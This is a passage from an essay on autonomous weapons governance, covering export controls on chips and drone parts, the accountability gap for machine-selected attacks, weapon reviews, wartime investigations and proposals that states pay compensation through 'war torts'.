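Suppliers can also restrict what others need to build a weapon. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. One reason it gave was that China could use them to speed up military decisions and improve autonomous military systems. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023.

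Chips suit a supplier agreement better than drones do, because a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines used to manufacture them, so a few governments can restrict most of the supply. Such restrictions could slow the development of large models for planning and decision support. They are much less useful against autonomous drones, which need only a small, widely sold computer like the one reportedly found in the Zaporizhzhia wreck.

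These controls also have a different purpose from Trager's scheme, which would need the United States and China to act together as holders. American chip policy is meant to keep China behind, and a government targeted by one supplier agreement has less reason to help enforce another.

### Unequal rights

A non-proliferation agreement for autonomous weapons would permanently allow a few states to use weapons that it forbids to the rest. India has refused to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considers the treaty discriminatory. Nearly all other states accepted the inequality, partly because each wanted its neighbours to forgo nuclear weapons too. The treaty also promised them civilian nuclear technology and disarmament talks, neither of which is in Trager's proposal.

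The inequality would probably matter more with autonomous weapons than with nuclear weapons, because armies use drones every day and a state that gave up autonomous weapons could expect to face them. Trager's answer is the security guarantee, which could satisfy a NATO member because it already has one. A guarantee is less likely to satisfy a state without allies, given what happened to Ukraine. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia later invaded. The assurances did not oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine, and a firmer promise might have deterred Russia, but the states that keep autonomous weapons would be reluctant to make such a promise to dozens of countries.

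### Copied software and commercial parts

Even if an exporter counts the drones it ships, the buyer can copy the targeting software onto thousands more. Trager concedes this but argues that a regime able to punish violators could still greatly reduce the spread, much as the treaty on biological weapons may have been useful even though the Soviet Union breached it. Copied software also loses value quickly in war. IISS's *UAVs* (2026), a study by a London research institute, describes how Russia and Ukraine often answer each other's jamming with technical changes within days. A state cut off from its supplier's updates might soon have drones that fail against a capable enemy, though they would still work against civilians or a weakly armed militia.

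Locks on commercial software would help less than locks on warheads. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its warheads out of unauthorised hands, but an army that has bought a drone to convert it into a weapon will try to remove the lock.

The hardware is also hard to control, because mass production relies on motors, batteries and electronics that anyone can buy. IISS reports that both armies evade restrictions through intermediaries and by making more parts themselves. However, so many of these parts come from China that Beijing could do more to limit the spread than the whole MTCR. Since 18 November 2026 China has required export licences for certain drones, autopilots and engines, citing non-proliferation among its reasons, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone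 Parts Used by Russia* (2026) reports that the rules cover parts for Russia's Shahed-type drones and that Ukraine welcomed the rules. Their effect will depend on which licences Beijing approves. Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026) reports that China eased controls on some common civilian products at the same time.

### Wartime producers

In 2022, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million small piloted drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Officials in Kyiv were already considering in 2024 how to let manufacturers export once they had met the army's needs (Gosselin-Malo, 2024, *Ukraine should lift export ban on reconnaissance drones, vendor says*). When the war ends, these companies will lose much of their main market, and Ukraine will need the money and allies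 that exports could bring.

A supplier agreement could let Ukraine sell piloted drones and restrict only swarms and software that selects targets. Western governments help to pay for Ukraine's defence, so they would have some influence over whether it accepted, but their armies want Ukrainian drones and the experience behind them. A customer who buys a piloted drone may also be able to add the restricted software later. The agreement could instead admit Ukraine as one of the holders, but Russia would object. Turkey, Israel and Iran could then ask for the same status, so the small group on which the proposal depends would keep growing.

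## Accountability for what an autonomous weapon does

Many armies would still have autonomous weapons under supplier agreements. Governments could instead require someone to answer for what those weapons do, by standing trial, explaining an attack or paying for the damage. Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that this can work, because of the accountability gap that supporters of a ban warn about.

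### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) discusses civilian machines that learn while people use them. One example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

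Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar idea to war. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try. Together the two papers give this argument:

1. People are responsible only for what they can control and foresee.
2. Nobody can fully control or foresee what a learning machine does.
3. Its designers are therefore not responsible, unless they were negligent.
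4. The commander who sent it is not responsible either.
5. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. Fighting justly requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths, so armies should not use such machines.

Philosophers have objected to every step. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener denies that responsibility always requires control. A careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck still owes the parents an explanation, and it would be callous to refuse one. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it. Many of the engineers, testers and users behind an AI system could meet that test, so the problem would be too many responsible people rather than too few. The argument is convincing about who owes an explanation, but it doesn't help a prosecutor, because a driver or general who took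 proper care can say so and escape blame.

The claim about learning machines does not apply to every autonomous weapon. An army can freeze a drone's software before launch, and the Geneva draft of December 2025 would restrict learning during an operation. Frozen software can still fail in surroundings that were not covered in its training, but testers can estimate how often, which they could not do for a weapon whose software keeps changing as it learns.

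Sparrow excuses the designers partly because they may have warned the army about the weapon's mistakes. But such a warning only moves the responsibility to the army. Sparrow also compares designers to parents, who are not responsible for what their adult children do. But designers choose the training data and decide whether the weapon keeps learning, and parents have no such power over an adult.

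For existing weapons, Sparrow accepts that a commander may be responsible, as with artillery shells that land off target. He excuses the commander only for future machines that really choose their own targets. Sparrow likens these to child soldiers, who are too independent for anyone to control and too young to blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from this comparison. They argue that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings they carried out, and that a machine's partial independence likewise does not excuse the people who armed it. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would look for those people throughout the chain of command.

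Sparrow thinks that punishment must make its object suffer, and that a machine able to suffer like a person would have the same moral claims as a soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would still put someone at risk. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the view that a robot cannot be a proper subject of punishment. The question hardly matters for a drone that recognises lorries, since scrapping a faulty one is maintenance rather than punishment.

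Simpson and Müller also deny that someone must be to blame for every death. Suppose engineers build a bridge to survive all but the worst flood in 300 years, and that flood destroys it and kills people. The deaths may be nobody's fault, and building the bridge may still have been right. They think the same can hold for weapons if officials set a proper standard of reliability and share the risks fairly. Sharing the risks fairly is harder in war, because passengers on a bus in enemy territory are endangered by the weapon but, unlike people who cross a bridge, don't benefit from it.

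Sparrow also allows for accidents, but objects to a weapon if there is typically nobody to hold responsible when it kills wrongfully. How often that happens depends partly on the rules armies adopt. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide this responsibility gap into four problems: whom to blame, who owes the victims an explanation, who answers to the public, and who has a duty to prevent harm. An army could solve the last three by assigning the duties in advance, even if no court could convict anyone.

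### A bus, a drone and a lost link

Suppose state A sends a drone to find army lorries in state B. An operator has to approve each target, but jamming cuts the drone's link to the operator. That morning, the commander had switched on a fallback setting that lets the drone attack without approval if its software classifies a vehicle as a military lorry with at least 90 percent confidence. The software classifies a civilian bus as a military lorry with 93 percent confidence, and the drone destroys the bus, killing 19 people.

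Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that causing deaths is not enough for a conviction. A prosecutor must also show intent, knowledge or recklessness (accepting a known risk). Under most existing law, ordinary carelessness is not a war crime.

| Who | What someone must prove | Likely result | What could change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Intended the deaths or knowingly accepted the risk | Not guilty | Saw the bus before the link failed and chose not to abort |
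| Commander | The same about the order, or failed to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime | Probably not guilty | Had read reports that the software confuses buses with lorries |
| Developer | Intentionally or recklessly contributed to a crime | Not guilty | Hid tests showing the same error |
| State A | The attack broke the law of war and was A's act | A's act, but perhaps lawful | A skipped a precaution it could have taken |

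The operator has the best defence but may still be blamed as the last person to touch the controls. The commander's case is less clear, because knowingly sending a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers into a town is reckless. Suppose tests show that a drone hits a civilian vehicle in 1 percent of flights in which it loses its link. The risk on one such flight may look acceptable, but over 300 of them the chance of at least one hit is about 95 percent. The officials who approved the fallback setting for the whole fleet were therefore much more certain that civilians would die than the officer who launched a single drone. Courts have little experience with this kind of statistical knowledge, and the law already tolerates some civilian deaths if they are not excessive.

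A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, explains that this doctrine does not fit autonomous weapons because a drone cannot form an intention, so it commits no crime that a commander could have prevented. The doctrine also requires that the commander had information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Human Rights Watch (2015) asked whether one robot's unlawful act would count as a warning about every robot of the same model. It often should, because drones with the same software will tend to repeat the same mistake, whereas soldiers can differ greatly in character.

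Some scholars would lower the standard for liability. Geoffrey Corn, an American military lawyer, proposes "procurement responsibility", which would hold the officials who buy a weapon responsible for failures they should have foreseen. Crootof objects that fatal accidents are so common in war that punishing negligence would make every commander a criminal. That seems exaggerated, since American military law already punishes some negligent killings, and the Netherlands and Azerbaijan allow prosecutions for war crimes committed through negligence. But such laws have led to few trials over civilians killed in combat, so they may not close the accountability gap either.

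The developer probably finished work long before the flight and never knew where the army would use the drone. The families could try to sue, but they would have to do so in a foreign court, perhaps during the war. American law also protects military contractors that followed the government's specifications and warned it of the dangers they knew about.

That leaves the state. Reisman's *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict* quotes the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907, which requires a belligerent that violates its rules to pay compensation "if the case demands". Additional Protocol I has a similar article. Crootof argues that A is responsible for what the drone does, whether lawyers compare it to a gun or to a soldier. The harder question is whether the attack was unlawful, because if A took every feasible precaution and its forces made an honest mistake, A may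 have broken no rule and owe nothing.

Even if A broke the law, B might be unable to take it to court. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, and by Crootof's count only 72 of the UN's 193 members had accepted its general jurisdiction in 2016. The United States, Russia, China and France had not. The passengers' families could not bring a case there themselves.

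### Reviews, tests and human approval

States can assign responsibility before an attack by making named officials approve the weapon. In a weapon review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, officials could have asked how A's drone behaves without a link and how often it mistakes buses for lorries. Those who signed the review would then have to explain their answers. But Reed reports in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* that most states have no regular procedure for such reviews. Researchers usually count about twenty states known to have one, although the protocol has more than 170 parties. The protocol doesn't require states to publish the results, and it is unclear which software updates call for a new review.

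The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Its main policy on autonomy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every target. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships from sudden attacks.

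Under the 2012 version, an uncrewed weapon that normally needed an operator to select its targets was not allowed to start selecting new ones when communications failed. A's drone would have broken that rule unless A had put it through senior review as an autonomous weapon. The review might have approved the fallback setting, but then particular officials would have accepted the risk in writing.

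This policy may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum was part of a push to speed up military AI, described in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried revision and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if it shortened testing or weakened human judgement. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still called the update pending and recommended tighter definitions. CSIS wants a larger change that would treat the whole chain of software that finds and attacks a target as a weapon system, so reviewers would have to examine decision-support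 software too.

Rules in a statute would be harder to drop than those in a directive, which an administration can rewrite without asking the legislature. A U.S. Senate panel has approved some rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Companies can also restrict what armed forces do with their models. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda on adopting AI at "wartime speed". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains them for contractors. The Pentagon also wanted AI contracts to permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused in February, arguing that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in domestic surveillance. The Pentagon said that it planned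 neither use, that the law already set the limits, and that a supplier should not decide how an elected government defends the country. Anthropic later went to court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's strongest point is that voters cannot remove a company's managers, whose restrictions might also interfere with an operation under way. But suppliers often know their products' faults better than buyers do, and an engineer who expects a weapon to kill the wrong people has good reason not to supply it. A company's limits bind only that company, however, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it.

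### What investigations have found

States have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces. In the bus case, a sealed record of commands could show that nobody approved the target, and the maintenance log could show who enabled the fallback setting. Even if nobody committed a crime, the army could dismiss or reprimand people. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that this administrative accountability gets too little attention.

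In 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people after a series of human errors and equipment failures, including the loss of a communications link. Military investigators concluded that the attack was not a war crime because the crew had not known the building was a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none. The public learned a good deal about what went wrong, but the military had investigated itself, and Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, never got the independent inquiry it asked for.

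In Gaza, the dispute is about what human approval of targets involved. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024, citing intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle this without the army's records. Israel dismissed two officers within days of a strike that killed seven aid workers in April 2024, but few inquiries have ended that way. Of 52 cases that Israel had said it was investigating or would investigate, 88 percent had stalled or closed without a finding of fault, according to a 2025 report by Action on Armed Violence, a British charity.

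Investigators in Ukraine have had better access to weapons than to the people who use them. A UN commission concluded in 2025 that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by hunting civilians with small drones in Kherson. Video from the drones showed that their human pilots could see whom they were attacking. The wreck from Zaporizhzhia may show that software chose the final target, but it cannot show what anyone in the Russian unit knew or intended. Autonomy could therefore remove the best evidence of intent, even when a commander meant to kill civilians.

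The war on Iran shows that human approval does not by itself close the accountability gap. On the first day, 28 February 2026, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 100 people, most of them children. American newspapers reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry blamed US forces and out-of-date target data. The reports did not establish what part AI had played, if any. If they are right, an officer could have approved the target in good faith, relying on data that someone else had failed to update. The pace of the campaign makes such mistakes harder to investigate. An investigator who needed a week for each of the 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours would take about 19 years to finish.

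### Making states pay without proof of fault

Criminal courts can do little for most of these victims. Crootof's 2016 article therefore proposes "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which someone owes compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. Under the proposal, a state would pay for any serious violation of the law of war by its autonomous weapons, even if nobody had been careless. Lawyers call this strict liability, and many countries apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

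Crootof prefers strict liability to a negligence rule for two reasons. Under a negligence rule, victims could hardly ever prove who was at fault for what a complex weapon did, or that anyone was. An army could also avoid paying by taking reasonable care on each flight, however many flights it made. Under strict liability, each additional flight increases the compensation the army can expect to pay, which gives it a reason to consider whether it needs the flight.

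A later article, also titled *War Torts* (Crootof 2022), proposes that states pay for civilian harm from lawful acts as well as unlawful ones. In the bus case, A could still argue under the 2016 proposal that an honest mistake broke no rule, but under the later one it would have to pay anyway. The later proposal also covers all weapons. If states had to pay only for harm from autonomous weapons, an army might shell the valley with unguided artillery instead, killing more civilians without having to pay.

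Payment without an admission of guilt has a precedent. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis combat system had mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, and the crew authorised the shot although other data suggested the airliner was no threat. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families but never admitted fault. Crootof infers that states may object more to moral blame than to paying. American forces also paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. But the United States could decide whom to pay and how much, so these payments do not show that it would accept a binding duty.

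Crootof suggests a special tribunal where independent lawyers could sue on behalf of victims whose governments would not. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) argues for a permanent system because one-off bodies, such as the claims commission for Ukraine, help only politically popular groups of victims. Lawfare's *The Case for War Torts* argues along similar lines. In December 2025, governments signed a convention to create the Ukraine commission, but Russia will not pay willingly.

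States have negotiated more than a dozen similar treaties on liability for environmental damage, but few have come into force. Crootof argues that states have more reason to accept a liability scheme for weapons because, without one, public anger after a disaster would lead courts to stretch criminal law, which states would like even less. The Vincennes case gives little support for this, since there was considerable anger but no court tried anyone. Under a liability scheme, a government could also come to treat civilian deaths as a cost it can afford, so prosecutors would still have to pursue deliberate killings, whatever the state had paid.

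### A norm between states

States could adopt part of this without a tribunal, by agreeing that whoever launches a weapon is responsible for what it does. A state would first have to acknowledge which weapons were its own. Many drones contain the same commercial parts, so wreckage may not identify the owner, and a state may be tempted to deny ownership. Russia still denies responsibility for the missile that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. States could mark their drones and give the serial numbers to a neutral body, which would open the list only after an attack.

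The owner would also have to explain a malfunction and repair the damage as if a person had made the mistake. In March 2022 an unarmed Indian missile landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction. In August it dismissed three officers after an inquiry found they had not followed standard procedures. The admission probably helped prevent retaliation, although India refused Pakistan's request for a joint investigation. The case also shows why an inquiry should not end with blaming the machine, since people set it up and decide when to use it.

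Governments have already stated, in the guiding principles of 2019, that they cannot transfer accountability to machines. Reed goes further and calls for "imputed accountability", under which a person or institution answers for a violation even without having committed it. In the earlier model of reputation, such a rule would raise b, the chance that others agree a breach took place, because the accused state could no longer escape blame by arguing about what the software decided. False reports of malfunctions would also be less useful, since the state would owe the same compensation whether or not the weapon had malfunctioned.

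But the norm must not treat an accident as an act of war, or governments will hide their accidents. A state should be able to pay compensation for the bus without admitting that it attacked civilians on purpose. Reciprocity could support such a norm between rivals that both expect to have accidents, since each would want an explanation when its own people died. It helps a weak state much less against a strong one whose territory it cannot reach.

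### Accountability comes after the deaths

Supporters of a ban object that accountability begins only after people have died. An apology can't undo the deaths of the passengers on the bus, and a trial held years later doesn't protect people on the next bus. A rule against attacking without approval when the link fails would have saved the passengers if A had followed it.

The reply is that people behave differently when they expect to answer for the result. Suppose A's drones lose contact on 10,000 flights a year, and on 0.5 percent of those flights they hit civilians, killing four people each time, or 200 a year. Making the drones return home when they lose contact would prevent 80 percent of these deaths, but A would lose military opportunities that it values at $30 million.

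| Payment for each death | Total bill without the change | Saved by the change | Worth $30 million to A? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | No |
| $5,000 | $1 million | $0.8 million | No |
| $250,000 | $50 million | $40 million | Yes |

Large, predictable payments would change A's decision in this example, but the few thousand dollars that American forces often paid in Iraq and Afghanistan would not. A government fighting for survival may ignore even large payments. The officials who choose the settings may also worry more about dismissal or a criminal charge than about a bill that taxpayers will cover. Delay weakens deterrence too. The Vincennes settlement came more than seven years after the attack, when officials who had shaped the ship's mission could have left office.
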